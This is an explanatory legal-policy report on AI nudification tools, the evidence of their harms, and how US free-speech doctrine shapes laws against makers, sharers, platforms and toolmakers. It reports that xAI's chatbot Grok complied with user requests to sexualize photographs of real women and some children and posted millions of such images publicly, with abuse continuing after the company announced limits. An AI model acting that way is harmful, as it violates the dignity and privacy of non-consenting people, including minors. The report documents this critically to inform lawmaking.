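# AI nudification of real people and the First Amendment

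## What nudification tools do and the free-speech rules that apply

Nudification is the use of software to make a realistic picture of an identifiable person that shows intimate parts the original picture did not show. The software needs only one ordinary photograph. For example, a user uploads a classmate's yearbook portrait and within minutes gets back an image in which the classmate, with the same face, appears naked. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, gives the example of the yearbook photo. The person pictured usually has not consented to the use of the photo or to the new image.

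American legislatures first responded by punishing the people who make or share these pictures. In 2026 Minnesota banned the tools themselves. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment, and on October 2 a federal appeals court granted an injunction suspending the law during the lawsuit, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

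### How the software makes the picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program gradually adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to reverse the process. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this as the core idea. The trained model can then start from pure noise and turn it into a new picture that resembles the ones it learned from.

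Changing part of an existing photograph requires a variation called inpainting. The software treats one region as missing, and the model fills it with something plausible that matches the surroundings. *Diffusion Models in Vision* (2022), another survey, describes one such method, which at every step takes the known region from the original photograph and generates only the unknown region. The first results had the right structure but the wrong content, and the method's developers corrected this by repeating the step several times.

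In nudification, the clothed part of the body is the missing region. Ding and colleagues point out that commercial undressing sites advertise only "generative AI," so the models they run are mostly unknown. Inpainting is therefore better understood as the general principle than as a description of any one product. Whatever the model, a photograph of a clothed person contains no record of the body underneath, so the software generates a body from patterns in pictures of other people. An undressing program from 2019, for example, could not produce images of men because its training pictures were all of women.

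A nudified picture shows an identifiable person with a fabricated nude body. Unlike an ex-partner's real intimate photographs, it exposes no private fact when posted, but people who know the victim will recognise the face, and many will believe the body is real. Much of the legal argument comes from this difference between real and fabricated pictures, because the older laws on intimate pictures were written for real photographs.

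### Dedicated services and general-purpose editors

Here, a nudification tool is any service that can make such a picture, whatever its purpose. A toolmaker is the company or person that develops or offers one. The category covers two very different kinds of business.

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 websites that offer to undress people in photographs. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their findings cover what the sites advertise, not how well the software works. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Half offered to depict the pictured person in a sexual act. Half mentioned that users should have that person's consent, and fewer asked users to confirm it. Five sold their highest-paying customers an interface that let other programs use the service. An adult could lawfully use such a site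 on a picture of their own body, but little in the marketing suggests that the owners intend this use.

Other tools can undress people in images but also have many other uses. An editor that can change a person's clothes can also make that person appear nude, unless its maker prevents it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers image editors, video generators, face-swap programs and the clothes-changing tools common in the fashion industry. The institute found articles and forum posts that recommended general-purpose tools for undressing people. Undressing was not the main purpose of these sites, but they appeared to lack safeguards against it.

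The difference between dedicated nudification sites and general image editors is the biggest problem the technology poses for people drafting laws. A law against tools designed for nudification covers the dedicated sites but misses general editors with poor safeguards, while a law against every tool capable of nudification also covers products whose output is overwhelmingly harmless.

A user may also not need a service at all. Developers of open-weight models publish their trained models for anyone to download and modify, and Ding and colleagues report that users have adapted such models into tens of thousands of variants for making nonconsensual intimate images, mostly of women. A nonconsensual intimate image is a real or fabricated intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that a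 small group of prolific producers on the anonymous forum 4chan spreads technical knowledge that makes it easier for newcomers to start.

### From face-swaps to chatbots

In December 2017 Reddit users were putting the faces of female celebrities onto the bodies of pornographic performers. The software required expertise, and the results were uneven. In 2019 a single-purpose undressing app removed the need for expertise and drew more than 95,000 active users. In the 2020s larger models made the pictures far more convincing, and an industry of paid undressing sites developed around them.

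The capability then reached general-purpose chatbots. WIRED reported that users had got ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to do the same and worse. Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls and posted them directly in the comments on X, so one product was now both making and distributing the images.

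xAI announced restrictions in January 2026. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, report that the company said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into bikinis, underwear and other revealing clothes. Whether a bikini picture is nudification at all depends on which body parts a statute counts as intimate, and legislatures have room to draw that line in quite different places.

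### What counts as speech

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and through the Fourteenth Amendment it binds the states as well as Congress. It restrains only governments, so it applies if Minnesota bans nudification by law but not if xAI bans it in its terms of service.

Speech under the First Amendment includes photographs and videos, as well as the acts of creating and distributing them, according to *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview the Congressional Research Service wrote for legislators. So a court may treat making a fake nude as speech even if the maker shows it to nobody. Conduct that expresses nothing isn't covered, so a state can prosecute a man who hacks into a phone to steal pictures, because the hacking statute targets the break-in regardless of what the pictures show.

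It is also unclear who is speaking when someone uses an AI tool. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, says it could be the company, the person who types the prompt, or the person who receives the image, since the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. He guesses that courts will eventually weigh all of these interests and that clear guidance is years away.

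### Speech the First Amendment does not protect

The Constitution does not protect a few historic categories of speech. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas named obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Child pornography, which most people in the field now call child sexual abuse material or CSAM, is also unprotected.

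| Category | What it covers | An example with images |
|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | Patently offensive depictions of sexual conduct that appeal to prurient interest and lack serious value | A hard-core fabricated sex scene with no artistic or political point |
| Child pornography (CSAM) | Sexual images of minors | A photograph of the abuse of a real child |
| Defamation | False statements of fact that damage a reputation | A fake nude of a teacher, sent to parents as a genuine photograph |
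| Fraud | Deception for gain | Selling software-made pictures as a celebrity's leaked originals |
| Incitement | Urging imminent lawless action that is likely to follow | A picture shown to an angry crowd with a call to attack the person in it at once |
| Speech integral to criminal conduct | Words or pictures that form part of another crime | A fake nude that arrives with a demand for money |

The legal meaning of obscenity is narrower than the everyday one. Under the Court's *Miller* test (*Miller v. California*, 1973), a work must meet all three conditions in the table, including that the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Ordinary nudity often does not qualify. Some nudified pictures of adults may therefore fit one of the table's rows, but many fit none.

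In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), a case about "fighting words" (insults likely to provoke violence), the Supreme Court held that a legislature may not single out messages it dislikes, even within a category of unprotected speech. By the same logic, a state that can ban obscene pictures generally could not ban only those that mock the governor.

### Content and the levels of scrutiny

If the speech is protected, the next question is whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies because of what the speech depicts or says, as a ban on realistic pictures of a real person's genitals clearly does. A content-neutral law applies whatever the speech depicts or says, like a city rule that sets the same size limit for all billboards.

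Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must usually satisfy strict scrutiny by proving that the law serves a compelling interest through the least restrictive means. The Supreme Court has accepted the physical and psychological well-being of minors as a compelling interest, but the government must also identify an actual problem. Laws that meet these requirements often fail because a less restrictive law would work. For example, if a state banned every nudified picture, including those that adults make of themselves, a challenger would argue that a ban with an exception for consenting adults would protect victims equally well. If the judge agreed, the state would lose even if the harm was grave.

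Intermediate scrutiny is the milder test and typically applies to content-neutral laws. The law must serve an important or substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive option. A version of this test also applies to restrictions on advertising. A state would have to meet it to limit advertisements for a lawful image editor, but not to limit advertisements for an illegal service.

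The choice of test can determine whether a law survives, as *Paxton* illustrates. Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The appeals court upheld it under rational-basis review, the minimal test that any law must pass and the usual one for laws that restrict only unprotected speech. The Supreme Court upheld it six to three under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the law burdened adults only incidentally while it kept children from material they had no right to see. The majority said that laws almost never survive strict scrutiny in practice. A state that required proof of age before anyone could generate sexual pictures might try to use the Court's reasoning about incidental burdens. An outright ban on the pictures would be much harder to describe as an incidental burden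 on adults.

### Attacking a whole law or one use of it

A person can challenge a speech law in two ways. In an as-applied challenge, they argue that the law cannot reach their own speech. For example, a painter facing prosecution over a satirical nude of a senator might argue that the state may not punish that picture. A win usually leaves the law in force for everyone else. In a facial challenge, they argue that the whole law is invalid, so the state could not enforce it even against the worst offender.

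Judges dislike facial challenges because they often rest on speculation about how officials will use a law, and because they stop officials from applying a law passed by an elected legislature even in ways that would be constitutional. Outside free-speech cases, the challenger generally has to show that the law has no valid applications, or no plainly legitimate reach.

The overbreadth doctrine is the exception that makes such a challenge realistic for speech. It lets a court strike down a law if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The challenger may even be someone the state could constitutionally punish, because the doctrine is meant to protect other people who would stay silent for fear of the law. A man who made a malicious fake of his neighbour could therefore argue that the same statute also threatens medical illustrators.

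In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws on social media, the Supreme Court tightened the method for deciding facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole. Judges may not look only at the typical case. For a ban on "all realistic nude pictures of real people", a court would have to list what the ban covers, such as malicious fakes, adults' pictures of their own bodies, anatomy lessons and political satire. It would then apply the right First Amendment test to each use and compare the valid applications with the invalid ones. The challenger generally has to prove that the invalid applications substantially outweigh the valid ones, but under strict scrutiny the government has to prove its law is justified. The Congressional Research Service notes that these two rules are in tension and that the burden of proof may shift somewhat as a result.

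In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty because its wording could cover hunting videos as well as animal fights. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration after reading it so narrowly that it covered little protected speech. Drafters cannot count on a court to narrow a law this way.

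Vagueness is a separate defect. If a law banned "indecent" edits of photographs, users would have to guess which edits were illegal, and prosecutors would have too much discretion. A law that listed the body parts it covered would avoid both problems.

### What the defendant knew

A mental-state requirement, which lawyers call scienter, makes liability depend on what the defendant knew, intended or recklessly ignored. A law without one imposes strict liability, so a company would owe the penalty for a user's nudified picture even if it did not know the picture existed and had tried to prevent such pictures.

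Strict liability can have a chilling effect on lawful speech. A cautious company that faces large penalties for pictures it cannot foresee may withdraw the whole tool, including its lawful uses. Kosseff regards the absence of any mental-state requirement as one of xAI's better arguments against Minnesota.

Texas law instead makes the owner of a website or app liable for a nudified image if the owner knew that the person shown had not consented, or failed to take the image down promptly after hearing about it, Levy and Ortutay report. A legislature could also choose an intermediate design, modelled on the New York law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1968 in *Ginsberg v. New York*. That law punished shopkeepers who knowingly sold sexual magazines to minors. A shopkeeper could plead an honest mistake about the buyer's age, but only after making a reasonable attempt to find it out. A similar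 defence could cover a toolmaker that had made reasonable efforts to block nudification.

### The questions a drafter must answer, in order

1. What harm will the law prevent, and what evidence shows that harm? Courts will look for an actual problem, so the legislature needs the evidence before it votes.
2. Whom does the law bind: the person who makes the picture, the person who shares it, the platform or the toolmaker? And what must that party have known?
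3. Which pictures does the law cover, and which of those does the First Amendment protect? The answer depends on how the statute defines an intimate part, a realistic picture and an identifiable person.
4. Does the consent of the person shown take a picture outside the law, and what happens when that person is a minor?
5. Which level of scrutiny will a court apply, and would a narrower law protect victims as well?
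6. Who will enforce the law, with what penalties, and can they reach a toolmaker that operates abroad under no real name?

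## How much harm can be shown

A state that restricts protected speech has to prove that it is addressing an actual problem. This has been easy for Minnesota so far because xAI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), concedes a compelling interest in blocking AI-generated sexual imagery. But a judge deciding whether a ban is too broad will also want to know how much of a tool's output is abuse, whether a picture hurts anyone before somebody shares it, and how many people use the tools lawfully. The evidence of injury is strong and the evidence on the volume of abuse is reasonable, but there is very little on lawful use.

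### The Grok episode

In late December 2025 Musk announced one-click picture editing on X, and on December 31 he posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days ending January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. X then limited image-making to paying users, about a week before it announced the ban on revealing edits of real people. That ban did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual pictures in private.

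The widely quoted estimate of 3 million sexualized images comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation. The center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as photorealistic sexualized images of people. The tool's F1 score, which accounts for both missed images and false alarms, was 95 percent. To find images of children, the researchers used AI and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18, and they counted 101 such images. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give an estimate of about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appear to depict children.

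The arithmetic is right. Three million sexualized images over eleven days, or 15,840 minutes, is about 190 a minute. Sexualized images of children make up 0.8 percent of that total and 0.5 percent of all the images. With a sample this large, chance could shift the 3 million estimate by only about 1 percent. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

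The definition is a much bigger problem than the sampling. "Sexualized" includes anyone in underwear or swimwear, so a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counts. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether an image was an edited picture of a real person, whether that person had consented, or whether the original was already sexual. The center acknowledges all of this.

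The estimate of 23,000 is not a count of child sexual abuse material either. The center's researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material, and their category includes children in bikinis. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos of her* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk denied being aware that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images". His denial and the estimate could both be true. Some of the pictures are disturbing whatever their legal label. For example, one user had Grok turn a child's before-school selfie into a picture of her in a bikini. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, that post was still on X on January 15, as were 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the sample.

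Minnesota legislators had these figures when they voted, because RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, had given them to a House committee in March 2026. The passage of RAINN's testimony that the state's lawyers quote leaves out the limits on consent and editing. A drafter would do better to put those limits in the record, because a challenger's expert will raise them anyway.

Two other teams reached lower shares with different methods. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one AI model that looked for women and another that judged whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41 percent or more, which implies at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. AI Forensics collected 20,000 images from the week starting December 25, and its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53 percent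 showed people in minimal attire. The group also collected 50,000 requests and found that 95 percent of the posts calling on Grok were replies to someone else's post. This is indirect evidence about consent, since people who want a picture of themselves altered have little reason to ask under someone else's post.

### A count that looks at the request

The most useful study for a court came later. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined the request along with the picture. They sampled public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026, after X had imposed its limits, and found 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for a sexualized picture of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. One researcher then read every flagged conversation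 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent. (They used only one reader to limit how many people had to look at the material.)

This 3 percent and the earlier 65 percent do not show that X's limits cut abuse twentyfold, because the two studies counted different things in different months. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualize a real person, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any photorealistic person in swimwear. Nobody has applied either definition to both periods. The later study does show that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, after the company had promised to stop it.

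Even with this careful definition, three of the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether the person was real or the result was intimate when they separately labelled a test set of 200 conversations. About 42 percent of the confirmed cases involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body. The others changed outfits, poses or body shapes, and many of those would fall outside a statute limited to nudity. None of the Grok studies counts images using a statute's definition of an intimate part, so the number that any given law would have covered is unknown.

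The abuse was also concentrated, with nine of the 839 users responsible for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. A state can argue that an easy-to-use tool lets one determined person do enormous damage, but a challenger can reply that the state should pursue such people rather than restrict the tool.

### Requests to a tool that does nothing

Counting the images a tool produces misses the requests it didn't fulfill. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tried to measure the demand. They put their own image-editing pages on a popular site for sharing AI models, which already had thousands of similar free pages. Their pages had no sexual branding and never produced an image. Instead, each user got an error message, and the researchers saved the request.

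In one week, researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73 percent as sexual, and 83 percent of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95 percent of those people. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 percent, or about 53, targeted a minor.

Press coverage turned this into a stronger claim. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that 60.6 percent of the requests were for nonconsensual deepfake nudes. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not give that figure, but multiplying 73 percent by 83 percent produces it. It therefore covers requests to "undress or otherwise sexualize", some of which did not ask for nudity. Nobody asked the people pictured whether they had consented, and the researchers say it is unclear how many were real and how many were AI-generated. A legislature could fairly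 find that about 60 percent of requests sought to sexualize a person in an uploaded picture.

The researchers think the true share on such pages is higher, because their page did not advertise sexual content. That may be right for unmoderated pages, but their figure could easily be too high for image editors in general, since people blocked by mainstream products have a reason to look for a page without filters. The study provides little evidence of what ordinary customers of a mainstream editor want.

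### The market for dedicated services

Evidence about the dedicated sites is less ambiguous, because their owners advertise the sites' purpose. In a peer-reviewed study of 20 such sites, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Gibson and colleagues found none that verified the consent of the person pictured. Only seven required that person to be an adult, and all seven put the rule in their terms of service, where few users would see it. The average price on the cheapest paid plans was 31 cents a picture. The study describes the market in July 2024, and the researchers do not claim that their 20 sites are representative.

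Nobody outside these businesses knows how many pictures they make, so web traffic is the usual substitute. In *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put the combined traffic of 31 sites at almost 21 million visits in May 2025. RAINN told Minnesota legislators that 16 sites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. Traffic may have fallen between the two counts, or the counts may have covered different sites or measured visits differently. Neither count can be converted into a number of pictures, because one visitor may leave at the payment page while another makes fifty.

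*From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on a freelance marketplace. Of these listings, 83 percent offered features that could produce deepfakes. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025.

### Teenagers and schools

Surveys reach victims whom image counts miss, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed about 1,200 people for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), according to a Thorn researcher in PBS's *How AI is being used to create explicit deepfake images*. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 and cites one by the Center for Democracy and Technology. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* covers a George Mason University study published in PLOS One.

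| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | About 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | Being the target of a deepfake nude | 6% |
| Thorn | The same people | Personally knowing a target | 1 in 8 |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | High school students | Having heard of a nonconsensual sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 | Having made AI-generated sexual content of any kind | 8% |
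| George Mason University | 557 people aged 13 to 18 | Being depicted in AI-made sexual images without consent | More than a third |

The 6 percent and "more than a third" figures are supposed to measure nearly the same thing, but the gap between them is too wide to be due to chance in samples of this size. The surveys must differ in wording or recruitment. As a rough check, 44 percent of respondents to the Common Sense Media survey had seen sexual content that they believed was AI-generated, and 11 percent of that group had seen such content of themselves, or about 5 percent of all the teenagers surveyed. This figure includes pictures the teenagers made of themselves and leaves out victims who never saw the picture, but it is far closer to Thorn's 6 percent. A legislature would be safer citing 6 percent, which would still mean one or two victims in an ordinary classroom.

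Students' answers about what they have heard are weaker evidence of how many victims there are. If news of one incident spreads through a school, hundreds of students can truthfully answer yes to the Center for Democracy and Technology's question because of a single victim.

The 8 percent figure is also easy to misuse. Common Sense Media asked, "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" Its definition included fictional characters and people in revealing clothes. Among respondents who had made such content or knew someone who had, 63 percent said it showed themselves or people they knew. The survey company weighted the answers to match census figures, but it recruited from opt-in panels, so the respondents are not a random sample of American teenagers.

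Individual incidents are better documented than their frequency. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudification app on social media photographs of more than 30 girls, who then had to keep attending classes with the boys. Journalists have since documented similar cases in dozens of schools.

### The 440,000 reports

One figure in Minnesota's brief may overstate how much child abuse imagery is made with AI. The state's lawyers write that by June 2025 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of suspected child abuse images from technology companies and the public, had received more than 440,000 reports "flagging child pornography created with generative AI". Press reports in early 2026 attributed much of the center's AI-related count to known abuse images that companies had found in the data they use to train models.

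An old photograph in a training set is evidence of a real crime, and a model trained on it may be better at producing new abuse images, but nobody made the photograph by nudifying a child. Until someone separates the two kinds of report, the 440,000 reports cannot be used to estimate how many AI-generated images exist, let alone how many children users have nudified. A drafter should ask the center how many reports concern newly generated pictures of identifiable children, and cite that number even if it is much smaller.

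### What the pictures do to people

Research on the harms of image-based sexual abuse predates research on nudification tools. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which McGlynn and others interviewed 75 people about such abuse, which includes both real and fabricated intimate pictures. The harms went well beyond immediate distress and included isolation and a rupture in victims' social lives. Ding and colleagues summarize research that found psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm. Because much of this work also covers real pictures, a challenger could argue that fabricated ones must cause less harm.

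The best evidence of harm is the testimony in Minnesota. On February 19, 2026, three women told a House committee that a man they all knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of other women. One of the three, Jessica Guistolise, put the number at over 80. He had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. She was afraid to leave her house for weeks, and because she doesn't know where the images are, she will have to tell potential employers about them.

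Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she learned what the man, her husband's best friend of 20 years, had done. Her doctors were worried, and she stopped going to work because she could not stop thinking about where the pictures might be. Megan Hurley had never taken or exchanged a nude picture. "It broke me open to be violated in this way," she told the committee. She missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify the other women.

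Much of the harm Kelly and Guistolise describe is fear that comes from not knowing who has the pictures. That fear begins when a victim learns that a picture exists, whether or not anyone can prove that the perpetrator shared it. This is the most important evidence in the record for a legislature that wants to regulate making the images as well as distributing them. It comes from victims of one perpetrator, so it cannot show how common such injuries are, but a state does not need a survey to prove that they are serious.

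People often make these pictures to humiliate the person shown. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysed online requests for sexual deepfakes and concluded that the desire for control and power was a more fundamental motive than sexual gratification, with some users posting the results publicly to do as much harm as possible. Others use the pictures for extortion. Minnesota's lawyers cite a guide for offenders, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, that recommends using nudified pictures to blackmail children. Its author claimed to have coerced 13-year-old girls into sending real intimate images, but the lawyers mention no evidence beyond that claim.

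Nudification also discourages speech. Ding and colleagues report that victims withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment, and people who have never been targets may do the same. In the Common Sense Media survey, 67 percent of teenagers were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a sexual deepfake. Of those, 23 percent said they now post pictures of themselves less often, and 9 percent had deleted social media accounts. These figures rely on teenagers' own explanations for changing their behaviour, and no one has tested whether a ban would reverse the change. A state could still use them to argue that the tools suppress speech as well as produce it.

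### Consensual use

A court would most like to know how often adults use these tools on themselves or on someone who has agreed, but no study measures this well. Fontana and colleagues come closest. Of their 1,526 confirmed cases, 57, or just under 4 percent, contained a request in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The researchers warn that this is only a proxy. A user who writes "make me" may have uploaded somebody else's photograph, and one who writes "make her" may be posting for a friend who agreed. The sample was also entirely public. Adults who want to see themselves nude would presumably rather do it in private, so 4 percent may be too low for Grok as a whole.

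People who study the industry disagree about whether the lawful use of nudification tools is significant. Indicator's Alexios, who has covered nudification for several years, reports never having found a convincing consensual use and calls the tools "99% abusive", though no measurement supports that figure. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence offered Indicator a hypothetical counterexample, closeted transgender people who want to see how their bodies might look after a transition, and a documented one, sex workers who had posted Grok-made nudes of themselves on X.

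The freelance marketplace may include a commercial version of the same thing. Just over half of the sellers there aimed their services at OnlyFans, a subscription site where many performers sell pictures of themselves. Some buyers may be performers altering their own pictures, and others may be putting a stranger's face on an invented model. The listings alone do not show which.

It is reasonable to infer that lawful use of dedicated nudification sites is rare, given their marketing and lack of consent checks. There is no similar basis for estimating lawful use of general-purpose editing tools. A legislature that wants to know what share of use is lawful before it votes would have to get that figure from the toolmakers, because outside researchers cannot see users' private requests.

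## Whom a law can bind: makers, sharers, platforms and toolmakers

A law on fabricated nudes can bind any of several parties: the company that offers the tool, the hosts and payment firms that keep that company running, the user who makes the picture and perhaps posts it, and the platform that shows it to other people. A law that binds parties earlier in this chain can prevent more abuse, but it will probably also restrict more lawful images, because a toolmaker knows much less than a poster about who is in a picture and what that person agreed to.

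### The person who shares

In the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress made it a federal crime to publish a "digital forgery", the Act's term for a fabricated intimate image of an identifiable person that looks authentic. To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, a prosecutor must prove that:

1. The defendant knowingly published the image through an online service.
2. A reasonable person who viewed the whole image could not tell it from an authentic one.
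3. The face, the likeness or some other feature, such as a birthmark, identifies the person shown.
4. That person did not consent to publication. Consent obtained by fraud or coercion does not count, and agreeing to the making of an image is not agreeing to its publication.
5. That person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
6. What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
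7. The defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Threatening to publish a forgery, for instance to extort money, carries up to 18 months. The Act exempts good-faith disclosures to police, courts and doctors, as well as people who publish forgeries of themselves.

Congress defined neither "knowingly" nor "publish", as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes, so a private message to one friend may or may not count as publishing. It is also unclear whether the defendant must know that the person depicted did not consent. The parallel crime for real photographs requires that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy, but the forgery crime has no such requirement. The statute therefore does not settle whether a man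 is guilty if he reposts a fake nude of an actress in the mistaken belief that she licensed it. Courts often read a knowledge requirement into criminal statutes, and they may well do so here.

The fifth element fits forgeries badly. Congress used the same words for real photographs, where they protect someone who shares a picture of a stage performer's nude scene. No one has exposed a fabricated body, but a defendant who faked a new image of a pornographic performer might still argue that the performer had already exposed "what is depicted" commercially. The second element leaves another gap, because a large "AI-generated" label across the picture arguably makes it distinguishable from an authentic one, even if it is still humiliating.

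The first element is harder to apply to Grok because Grok itself posted the pictures on X. A prosecutor could argue that the user published the picture by requesting it in a public thread. xAI could argue that it did not knowingly publish a particular picture that none of its employees had seen.

Minnesota passed its own laws two years before Congress did. According to the research staff of the Minnesota House of Representatives, they closely resemble the state's "revenge porn" laws, which cover real private images. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes the criminal statute, section 617.262, as *Nonconsensual dissemination of a deep fake depicting intimate parts or sexual acts*. It covers private messages, because giving the image to even one person other than the victim is enough. The prosecutor does not have to prove harm. The basic offence is a gross misdemeanor, but the maximum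 rises to three years in prison if the defendant acted for profit, meant to harass the victim or posted the image on a website.

A companion statute, section 604.32, lets victims sue. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Cause of action for nonconsensual dissemination of a deep fake* (2025), a court can award damages, the defendant's profits, legal fees and a penalty of up to $100,000, paid to the victim. The crime covers a person who "reasonably should know" that the victim did not consent to the sharing, but the civil statute requires actual knowledge. A careless sharer could therefore go to prison without owing the victim anything under section 604.32. Legislatures normally require a more culpable mental state for prison than for damages, so a drafter who borrows from Minnesota should probably swap the two standards.

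The exceptions differ too. Both statutes exempt images that relate to a matter of public interest and serve a lawful public purpose, but only the civil one requires the sharer to label the image clearly as a deepfake and try to stop it from spreading further. A newspaper that printed an unlabelled deepfake to report on a smear campaign would have a defence to the criminal charge but might still lose the lawsuit.

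Laws against sharing are the easiest to defend under the First Amendment of any discussed here. They treat the victim's lack of consent as the wrong, and they apply to someone who chose to show a particular picture to others. Riana Pfefferkorn told Indicator that Minnesota's revenge porn law survived a constitutional challenge because it had limits of this kind, on consent, knowledge and protected speech. But these laws apply only after an image has been shared, when copies may already have spread widely, and they do not cover a person who makes such images and keeps them private. Neither state statute covers the man who made sexual images of more than 80 Minnesota women unless somebody can prove that he showed a picture to someone else.

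### The person who makes the image

Some legislatures have made creation itself a crime. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a fabricated intimate image of an adult without the adult's consent or a reasonable belief that the adult consents. The offence took effect in February 2026. Prosecutors need not show that the maker shared the image, wanted to humiliate anyone or had a sexual motive. A second offence covers asking someone else, such as a freelancer, to create the image.

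Section 21.165 of the Texas Penal Code similarly makes it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute a sexual deepfake without the effective consent of the person it appears to show. The 2023 version applied only to videos, and the legislature later extended it to still pictures.

The main argument for a creation offence is the testimony of the Minnesota victims, whose fear began when they learned that the images existed. Such an offence also gives the police a reason to act before anything is online. Its practical weakness is that it is hard to detect, because people make these images alone, on their own devices, and victims usually find out by accident or not at all. The defendant also has a stronger free-speech argument than in a sharing case, because the state is punishing the creation of a picture that its maker may never have shown to anybody. British legislators did not have to satisfy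 the First Amendment, so their offence is a useful drafting model but not evidence that an American version would survive a constitutional challenge.

### The DEFIANCE Act

Federal law gives victims of digital forgeries no clear right to sue. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly create one. In 2022 Congress created a civil claim for people whose intimate images someone disclosed without consent, but *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, says it is unsettled whether that claim covers forgeries. The argument against coverage is that Congress treats real images and forgeries as separate offences and did not amend the 2022 law to add forgeries, so it must have meant to leave them out. The argument for coverage is that the TAKE IT DOWN Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the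 term the 2022 law uses.

The DEFIANCE Act would end this argument by giving victims an express claim. The bill covers anyone who "knowingly produced or possessed the intimate digital forgery with intent to disclose it", knowingly disclosed it, or knowingly solicited and received it. The defendant must have known or recklessly disregarded that the victim did not consent.

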